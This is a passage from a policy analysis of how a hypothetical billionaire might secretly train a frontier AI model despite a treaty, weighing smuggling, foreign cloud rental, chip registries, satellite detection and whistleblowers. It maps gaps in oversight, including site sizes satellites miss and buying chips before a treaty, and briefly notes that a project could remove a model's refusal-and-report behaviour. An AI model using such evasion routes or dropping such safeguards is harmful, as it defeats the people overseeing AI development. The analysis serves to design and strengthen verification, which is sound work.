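Chinese buyers belonged to a large market with steady demand, so smugglers could build businesses around them. The press found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and CNAS counted 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese shopping sites. Our founder would find no such market in a small non-party state and would have to rely on a few suppliers, any of whom could report her. She might be able to buy from Chinese dealers if China stayed out of the treaty, but if it joined, its police and customs officers would be looking for the chips they now ignore.

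A private actor has the advantage of having to buy only once. Epoch AI assumes a fairly high rate of detection because catching a repeat smuggler exposes all the earlier shipments. A one-time buyer has no earlier shipments to expose, so her chance of being noticed could be well below a quarter. Journalists have documented single orders of 2,000 to 2,400 chips, and a handful of purchases of that size would be enough for a 10^26 run.

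A coalition of supplier states could also do much more than BIS has tried. American law does not require the owner of an H100 in Texas or Frankfurt to tell anyone where it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which inspectors would record chips as they left the factory and track them for the rest of their working lives. It counts fewer than twenty factories that make the most advanced chips, which is few enough for permanent monitoring. Smuggling under today's controls is therefore weak evidence of how many chips would escape such a system.

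But a treaty would have less room for error. Export controls can leak badly and still slow China down, because their effect depends on how many chips Chinese developers can use in total. A treaty with MIRI's threshold could fail if a violator ran 80 H100s for a year, and Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers took about 8,000 times that many chips to China. If the ban started at 10^27 FLOP, a violator would need about 80,000 chips for a year. That is still only an eighth of the middle estimate, but a purchase that large would be hard to hide from suppliers and governments.

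American policy has also been inconsistent. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and lifted the restriction in July. In January 2026 it eased the rules for some more powerful chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the conditions, which include a promise from the exporter that no barred user will get access, even remotely. Each change altered which chips were worth smuggling. A treaty would be harder to revise than a regulation, so the incentives to smuggle should be more stable if its members kept enforcing it.

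### Renting chips in another country

A developer with remote access to chips does not have to smuggle them. Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology that cross a border, and a chip rented remotely does not cross one. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user.

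BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 to cover chips exported to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether renting counted. Companies took the silence as permission. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there filled with hardware. In May 2026 BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

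The supply of chips for rent is very large. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a May 2026 essay, estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. Even if this single rough estimate is several times too high, the 8,000 chips our founder needs would be a tiny share of the rental market.

On 19 November 2026, the United States brought in a rule against large-scale renting by Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American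 arms embargo. The limit is about 758 H100s by the National Law Review article's calculation, and it applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an owner who starts using installed chips to serve restricted customers above the limit needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original export. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train models for a restricted company, so the company can't avoid the rule by hiring an unrestricted firm to do the training.

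Separate licence requirements now apply to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has American headquarters or an American parent company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. Our founder might want to rent computing power in these countries.

But the rule would not stop her. It depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so an American billionaire with a company in a neutral country falls outside it. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, which hold nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. And it limits the amount of hardware, whereas the draft treaties limit the total computation in a training run. A customer who rented 758 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks and come close to 10^25 in a year. To use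 the rule as a model for a treaty, states would have to apply it to every customer, wherever the chips were, and count chip-hours as well as chips.

They would also need a firmer legal basis. Congress has considered but not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud services. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without that law. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a restricted company used more than half of the computing power, which would make some past rentals illegal. A state that joined a treaty could avoid this dispute by passing a law that names computing services directly.

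### What a cloud company can learn about its customers

The November rule relies on "know your customer" checks, a practice borrowed from banking. A chip supplier must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, and whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before the sale. This puts pressure on operators that American officials could not inspect, because they may lose their next shipment if they refuse to answer.

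Identity checks work best when the customer's identity is the problem, as when a new company in Singapore belongs to a Chinese parent or its director is on a sanctions list. Our founder is a well-known businesswoman who owns an AI laboratory, so she has an ordinary reason to rent thousands of chips. Even a perfectly accurate check would only confirm who she is, and the provider would still have to rely on her word about what she meant to train. If she used a company with a different nominal owner, the check might catch her, but only if the provider could trace the money or the ownership through countries that keep such records and share them.

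Usage records are more informative, and providers already collect them for billing. Ansari lists the chip type, hours used, network connections between chips and electricity drawn, and judges this kind of monitoring ready to use now. Inspectors can use the hours to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. At full speed, an H100 performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a customer who has used fewer than about 280,000 chip-hours cannot have completed a run of 10^24 FLOP on those chips. That threshold would be lower for lower-precision arithmetic, which lets the same chip do more operations per second. A provider could apply the test without looking at the customer's code or data.

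If usage exceeds the ceiling, someone has to work out what the chips were doing. Ansari cites software that could tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power and network traffic. But the researchers tested it on customers who were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested it against disguise. A treaty would also need to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which the software does not do. Many lawful AI companies would pass 280,000 chip-hours every month, so a low threshold would give inspectors many cases to examine.

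Each provider also sees only its own part of a customer's activity. Ansari warns that a customer can divide its work among several providers or countries, which makes coordination between providers the main difficulty. A treaty body could combine the records if all providers in party states had to report large customers to it. A provider in a non-party state would report only if its chip suppliers made that a condition of sale. Chips that a company owns and runs itself, wherever they are, would not appear in any cloud provider's records.

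Renting is a serious risk for a secret project because the provider can cut off access in the middle of a training run, and its records remain as evidence even if the customer destroys her own. Our founder would be safest with a provider that had reason to protect her, such as one that she or her host state owned. Otherwise, she might prefer to pay much more for chips that nobody could switch off.

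### Early effects on Chinese laboratories

The November rule is only weeks old, and reports of its effects come mostly from unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot, a Beijing laboratory that rents most of its training capacity abroad, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing. A person familiar with the company said chips available in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about theirs.

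Another Chinese laboratory, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), missed its November target for a new flagship model, and a source said the rule could push the release into 2027. But the rule cannot explain all of the delay. One of the sources partly blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said these defences would affect minor releases sooner, while limits on renting would affect the large training runs behind flagship models more.

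The effect of losing access also depends on what computing power a laboratory can get in its own country. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors. A private actor in a small non-party state would have no domestic chipmaker like Huawei, so the same loss of access could end its project instead of delaying it by six months.

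For now, though, the rule may have made renting easier for anyone it does not cover. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity because they can no longer serve some of their Chinese customers. Operators with idle chips and loans to repay have a reason to accept a new customer without asking many questions. A treaty that cut off only some renters could create the same kind of surplus in non-party states.

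### Keeping track of every chip

Smuggling and secret renting would both be harder if governments knew where every advanced chip was. The simplest tool is a registry in which owners declare which chips they have and where, and report each sale or move. Inspectors would visit and check a random sample against the list. Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could set this up in less than a year. It would catch an owner who sold registered chips and could not produce them, as long as inspectors checked the identity of the hardware itself. Decoys could fool an inspector who only counted machines and read labels, but they could not pass an electronic check that relied on a secret key stored inside the genuine chip.

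Location verification uses the same kind of key to estimate where a chip is. Servers in known places send the chip a request that only the holder of its key can answer, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance of the server. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip could be far away or the connection could be poor. Several servers can usually narrow the chip's location to a region or country, but not to a building.

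Ansari cites an estimate that the method's network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Its weak point is that someone who extracted the key from a chip could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips are not secure enough, and expect a reliable system to take two to four years. But they have in mind attacks by the most capable governments. A billionaire's laboratory would find it much harder to break the protection on thousands of chips, so a system that China or the United States could defeat might still work against our founder, though it might not work against a private firm with a government's help.

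Even a secure system would show only where a chip is, not who is using it or for what, so it would help against smuggling but do nothing about remote access. It also works only while the chip is connected to the internet. If 8,000 chips in one country stopped responding in the same month, inspectors would know that something was wrong, but they would still have to find the chips. Under some proposals, a chip would slow down or stop if its location could not be verified or its licence could not be renewed. Many governments would object to buying hardware that another country could disable, and Ansari rates such mechanisms as still needing research.

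Counting operations inside the chip would come closest to measuring what the draft treaties regulate. H100s already have counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate of eighteen months to four years to develop a secure version, and another four years before enough chips had it. A device fitted next to existing chips might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest it would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, but installers would first have to know where the chips were.

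Adoption so far is piecemeal. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software to confirm which country a chip is in, though customers choose whether to use it. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports that the US Congress approved the Chip Security Act, which would put tracking technology into chips, on 26 March 2026, but the bill does not appear to have become law. The November rule requires monthly reports on chips that go to American-owned recipients in the five newly restricted countries. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These measures could become parts of a registry, but none covers all the chips in even a single country.

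The chips already in use are the hardest to register. There were already millions of them in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record. A registry that included 99% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counts worldwide would still omit 171,000, more than twenty times what our founder needs for a 10^26 run. At the recent rate of growth, chips made before a given date would fall to about 30% of the world's computing power after one year and 9% after two. But a treaty that halted frontier development would probably slow that growth.

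Our founder's best opportunity to get chips is therefore before the treaty takes effect, when she can buy them legally and nobody has to record where they go. She would know from the negotiations that a treaty might be coming. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring manufacturers, server makers and distributors to preserve their sales records as soon as talks begin. A small number of firms sell most of the hardware, so inspectors could use their invoices to identify the first buyers of a large share of it, though not to trace where it went afterwards.

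## Could a hidden AI project be found?

Suppose our founder bought 8,000 H100s before the treaty took effect, so no registry lists them. Governments that want to stop her must first find out where the chips are and what she is doing with them. Their chances depend partly on the size of her site, but more on whether the host state helps them look.

### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten ask which inspection task would fail first as violations require less computing. Watching known chips is the most manageable task. Owners would move them into monitored buildings, where cameras film the machines, sensors measure electricity and network traffic, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. If doubts remained, inspectors could cut power to the whole building. Tracking new chips from the factory to a monitored building is also feasible,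 because so few factories make advanced chips that governments could halt production if they lost track of it.

The search for hidden chips has no such last resort, because nobody can switch off a machine without knowing where it is. Smaller sites are also harder to find, because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect this search to fail first. But if the tracking of new chips works, no more chips can reach a hidden site, so a state needs only one thorough search, when it joins the treaty.

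This ranking assumes that states let inspectors in. In a non-party state that refuses, watching known chips also fails at sites of any size. Under a partial agreement, tracking new chips is the most reliable method, because it requires cooperation from the supplier states rather than the host state.

### What size of site satellites can find

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites this large or larger are mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite images, if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. If the owner conceals the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

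Cooling equipment can make a large AI site stand out from above, but smaller sites are harder to identify. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers, yet it can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so that much cooling on such a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 could fit in a shipping container with no distinguishing features on the outside.

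The table lists these findings beside figures from MIRI's draft. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly a cluster of each size could break the draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, and propose dates by which authorities should have found each cluster.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Visibility from above, if not concealed | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full speed | Deadline for finding it |
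|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | 3 hours | First day |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | 28 hours | First day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing feature | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | No distinguishing feature | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls close to when a cluster of that size could first break the ban. A real training run, at 40% of full speed, would take two and a half times as long, which gives the authorities some margin. Scher and colleagues expect the early deadlines to cover most of the world's AI chips, because a few very large sites hold most of them. Police and tax officials in a party state might meet the deadlines, but a non-party state would have no reason to try.

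How useful satellites are depends heavily on the training threshold. Reaching 10^27 FLOP takes a thousand times as long as reaching 10^24 on the same chips. Even at full speed, it would take a site with 10,000 chips more than three years, and one with 1,000 chips more than thirty. Enforcing a treaty with Miotti's or Aguirre's threshold would therefore mainly require finding large sites, which satellites do well. Under MIRI's threshold, about 80 chips running for a year are enough for a violation, and satellites would not detect them. Our founder's 8,000 chips, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a year, would draw roughly 8 to 12 megawatts, which is at the edge of what satellites can reliably find.

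That edge is uncertain because it comes largely from one piece of open research. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the sample provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

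The program's hit rate also doesn't account for false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a worldwide search of a million large buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Investigators would have to resolve each one by other means, and they could not enter buildings in non-party states.

Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about searching for buildings. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and expect that a government could hide a site of that size. They also note that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 1-megawatt site in five years could do about as much computing as a 10-megawatt site does today. A treaty that tracked new chips would limit this effect, because a hidden project could not replace the chips it started with.

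### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centres. More than 80% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024 went to work unrelated to AI, so searching all of them would intrude on many irrelevant businesses and on secret government networks. Chip sales records lead more directly to the sites that house AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though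 no single owner is likely to have more than a small part of those chips.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers mostly combine satellite images with building permits and company statements, and they cover only large facilities. An earlier dataset included smaller ones, but Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that this dataset captured 10% to 20% of the computing power in such clusters in early 2025, and its coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. Governments that could demand invoices and delivery addresses should be able to locate a much larger share of the chips.

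They would still miss some chips. In a post on covert projects, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000. Even the low end of MIRI's range exceeds the 8,000 chips our founder needs. But most of the missing chips would probably be in small lots with many owners, and she would have to buy them without anyone noticing. MIRI expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

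### What the host state has to allow

Sources of evidence differ in how much cooperation they need. The table shows which would remain if a non-party state refused to help.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it needs from the host state | If the host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large sites and construction work | Nothing | Remains |
| Aircraft | Finer detail of a building's exterior | Use of its airspace | Mostly lost |
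| Electricity records | Large, steady users of power | Cooperation from utilities | Lost |
| Supplier records | Who bought chips and other equipment | Nothing, if the supplier is in a party state | Partly remains |
| Financial records | Who paid whom, and how much | Nothing, if the bank is in a party state | Partly remains |
| National intelligence | Location, staff and purpose | Nothing | Remains |
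| Whistleblowers | Anything that an insider knows | Safety for the person who reports | Remains, at greater risk to the informant |
| Inspections | Which chips are present and what they do | Entry to the site | Lost |

Electricity records can shorten a list of suspected sites, but they can't identify an AI project by themselves. Data centres run day and night, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. If the threshold were lowered to 0.1 megawatts, the list would include millions of ordinary American businesses. A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in a utility's records.

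*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides chips, and that the makers of these components also keep records. Financial audits can check whether an organisation's spending matches what it claims to do. Owners can have documents forged, but whoever forges them may later report it. These records could expose our founder even if her project is in a friendly non-party state, because her bank at home and her equipment suppliers would still have copies.

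Inspections are the clearest way to check for a hidden project, and MIRI's draft treaty allows them on short notice. Once its Executive Council agrees by consensus that there is credible evidence, the state concerned has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The site's operators could delete files in a day, but they probably couldn't get a thousand servers past the officials. The draft caps these inspections at 20 a year in each party's territory unless the Council changes the limit.

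The draft does not require a non-party state to admit anyone, and the state can decline the Council's requests for information. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. That inference is much weaker for a state that never agreed to inspections, since it might refuse out of pride or to protect commercial secrets or national security.

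Scher and colleagues used their judgement, rather than measurements, to rate how well each method could help find clusters of different sizes. For checks by other countries, only mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking and whistleblower programmes got the top rating at every size, down to 16 chips. Mandatory reporting has no force in a non-party state, so only supply-chain tracking and whistleblower programmes would be left to find a small site there.

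### A visible building with an unknown purpose

A large data centre in a tolerant non-party state may be easy to find. Commercial satellites already photograph such sites, and several efforts track their growth from public images, including the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Governments can share these images without exposing a spy or a secret sensor.

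Images of a data centre reveal very little about what the chips inside are doing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may leave it "in the dark" about who uses the site and how much. Intercepting network traffic would be of limited help, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

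If our founder rented a tenth of a large commercial site, the other customers' work would make her project harder to detect, and the most useful evidence would have to come from people who knew what she was training.

Intelligence agencies can look for those people without the host's permission, but few countries have agencies capable of it. MIRI warns in its post on non-party states that even states that pose no direct threat are a burden because someone has to pay to monitor them, and that this cost is highest early on, when few parties share it. The draft treaty encourages parties to help detect dangerous work in non-party states but does not oblige them to. It relies on the United States and China, which would each run their own verification effort and receive all the information the treaty's technical body collects.

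Baker and colleagues think smaller countries could rely on this arrangement because each of the two powers has its own reasons to catch the other cheating. It should work at least as well against a private laboratory in a third country, because both powers would want to find it. A host country that was friendly with one power would still have to worry about the other finding the laboratory.

### What a private actor lacks

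Most research on verification assumes that the violator is a powerful government, which could hide a project in ways our founder can't. Scher and Thiergart mention that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more, so a government could power a hidden site without involving an electricity company. It could also put the site on a military base, close the airspace above it and imprison anyone who talked.

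Some methods that would fail against a government, including location tracking of chips, might therefore work against her. Scher and colleagues also suggest sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Governments could also offer to buy old chips, including broken ones that somebody might otherwise repair. Both would be most useful for small clusters, where satellites don't help, but a government must be willing to run them.

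An unusual location is unlikely to make up for a wealthy private actor's disadvantages in hiding a project. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that underwater data centres are a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, although the risk is not zero.

Private groups can sometimes gain a state's advantages in hiding a project. A reader of MIRI's post on covert projects asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from attempting superintelligence, since cartels are rich and hard to defeat. MIRI replied that the coalition would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people have the necessary knowledge, and that social pressure would keep most of them from joining, but conceded that the problem was not trivial. A cartel's main advantage would be its power to intimidate witnesses and local officials.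 A founder whose host government protects her has a similar advantage, so inspectors would have to treat her project much like a state's.

A private project can keep the number of people who know about it very small, which is one advantage it has over most government programmes.

### People who might talk

Frontier models have needed large teams. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people named as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many data-centre builders and maintenance staff, who might also notice something wrong.

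The more people know about a hidden project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and each decides independently, the chance of at least one report that year is 78% with 150 people and 26% with 30. The 1% is an invented figure, and colleagues influence one another, but the calculation suggests that halving the team reduces the chance of a report about as much as halving each member's chance of reporting.

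AI agents could therefore make whistleblowing less effective by replacing staff. Baker and colleagues expect some people, including managers and hardware technicians, to remain even if AI does all the engineering. They also suggest that governments could require AI agents that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A project with its own copy of a model could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would know the reason.

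MIRI's draft is meant to make reporting safer. Its ban on retaliation covers suppliers, officials and families as well as employees, and it cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from speaking to the treaty's authorities. It also offers asylum, which has precedents in American law. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

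Scher and colleagues mention cash rewards for informants only as an option, because they might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. That objection is weaker when the informant would be betraying a private employer. A reward might not tempt an engineer who earns $5 million a year, but technicians and delivery drivers earn far less, and some of them know where the chips are. The engineers would probably care more about a clear promise of immunity than about cash.

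The ban on retaliation does not bind a non-party host government, which may treat a whistleblower as a criminal. An employee can still speak out after leaving the country, so our founder might discourage her staff from travelling. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes work best when inspectors regularly meet employees in person, but those meetings would require the host government's consent.

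The movements of researchers are another clue. MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important AI researchers stopped working at the frontier, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. Intelligence agencies could keep track of 500 people. If several of them left their jobs in the same year and moved to the same country, investigators would have a reason to look there, even if they had never heard of our founder's laboratory. She could avoid this by hiring less prominent people, but the work would be somewhat worse.

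### Many small sites

Splitting a training run among many small unregistered sites can weaken a rule that requires only larger clusters to register. MIRI's draft forbade such splitting, but the owner of a single site could deny that it was part of a larger run.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes to close the gap by adding a limit on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, would have to be registered even if its computing speed was below the existing limit. Inspectors who found an unregistered cluster above the memory limit could then prove an offence without showing what else the cluster was connected to. In MIRI's simulations, the change makes illicit distributed training much more expensive and forces it to use many more sites. The simulations extrapolate from published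 experiments to untested scales, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The extra sites help investigators because each needs premises, electricity and visits from technicians, any of whom might report it. MIRI relies on whistleblowers and inspections to find the rest, since evidence at one site could lead inspectors to others. It concludes that the whole operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. The annual cap of 20 inspections is enough for a few suspicious data centres, but it may be too low for a large number of small sites unless each visit produces good leads. The Council could raise the cap only by consensus.

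All of this applies only to party states. In a non-party state, our founder does not have to register anything, so she would not need to divide the work, and the memory limit would not affect her.

### How the chance of detection grows

A project has to avoid discovery for as long as it lasts. If investigators have a 20% chance of finding it in any one year, it has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of staying hidden for five years, so they have a 67% chance of finding it in that time. If the yearly chance is 30%, the five-year chance is 83%. In general, the probability of detection within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance in one year.

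The formula assumes that a project's chance of being caught is the same every year, however long it has survived. That may be wrong, because projects differ and the careless ones tend to be caught early. Suppose half of all projects face a 35% yearly chance of detection and the other half only 5%. The average in the first year is still 20%, but investigators would find only 56% of the projects within five years, rather than the 67% the formula gives. Nearly nine in ten of the surviving projects would be careful ones, so the chance of catching a survivor in the sixth year would fall to about 9%.

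The yearly chance of discovery can also rise, for example when employees leave or quarrel with the founder, a bank changes its rules, or a better satellite comes into service. Nobody has measured the real probabilities for AI projects, so these figures only illustrate the calculation.

Our founder could make her site harder to spot by using fewer chips, but training would then take longer, giving investigators more time to find it. To complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three months, she would need about 32,000 chips, and satellites should find a site that large unless she concealed it well. With 2,000 chips, the site would be hard to recognise from above, but the run would take four years. If investigators had a 20% chance of finding the site each year, they would have a 59% chance of finding it before the run ended. The risk of being found also begins well before training, when she starts hiring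 people and preparing a building.

A violator who wants only to pass MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP hardly faces this choice. About 80 chips could pass it in a year, and if five people knew about the chips, the chance that one would report them is only about 5% under the 1% assumption. Investigators would then have the best chance of finding the chips through supply records, which are least complete for small purchases made before the treaty.

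## Does evasion become easier as AI methods improve?

A hidden group of eighty H100s is tolerable for now, because any model trained on it in a year would be weaker than many already on sale. The group becomes a serious problem if researchers learn to train far more capable models on the same number of chips.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that lower the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes better data and training techniques in this, as well as better algorithms. If progress is threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train last year takes a third of that this year.

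Several estimates are close to that rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running models that reach a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper chips and competition between sellers, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure with two similar ones: an Epoch AI estimate that the compute requirement halves every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

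Other methods give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used two generations of Meta's Llama models to reach central estimates of four- to eightfold a year, though one of its ranges runs from no progress to tenfold. Eli Lifland guessed about 6.3-fold a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The estimate includes only models that reached a given level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model, so it measures how little compute a follower needs to repeat what a leader has done. This is the relevant measure for a project that wants to copy frontier models. But 60-fold is probably too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and add reasoning training that older models lacked.

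Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, though different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a hidden project could not get all of the gain from published papers, because companies can describe a method without releasing their data.

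If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, it takes ln R ÷ ln g years to fall by a factor of R. The table gives this time for four values of g.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to halve | Time to fall 10-fold | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
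| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

If the compute needed to train a given model fell 100-fold, our founder would need 80 chips instead of 8,000. If it fell threefold a year, by early 2031 she could match the result of a 10^26 FLOP training run from 2026 on a site the size of a shipping container.

### Would progress continue at this rate under a treaty?

All these rates come from years in which companies spent more and more on computing, much of it for experiments. A halt would end that growth. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Time horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They show that if spending on compute also produces better algorithms,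 time horizons should grow in proportion to compute, so slower growth in compute would mean slower progress overall. They describe their experimental support for this as limited.

Barnett (2025) is less hopeful, concluding that caps on compute or chips alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He catalogued 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Many needed so little that they could have been developed even under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s per developer.

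These results conflict less than they seem, because Whitfill and colleagues consider the industry's total spending, while Barnett considers the size of a single project. A treaty that closed the frontier laboratories would reduce the number of people and experiments, even if each remaining experiment was small enough to be legal. Barnett also found that the requirements of the more demanding innovations double each year, so a fixed cap should exclude more of them over time.

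MIRI guesses that losing the 500 most important researchers would cut progress to a third of its current pace. If so, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.44-fold, close to the first row of the table, and a 100-fold reduction would take about 12.6 years instead of about four. That difference is large enough to decide whether a treaty is worth having, and it depends mostly on whether a few hundred researchers keep working in the field.

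### Do small projects get the full gain?

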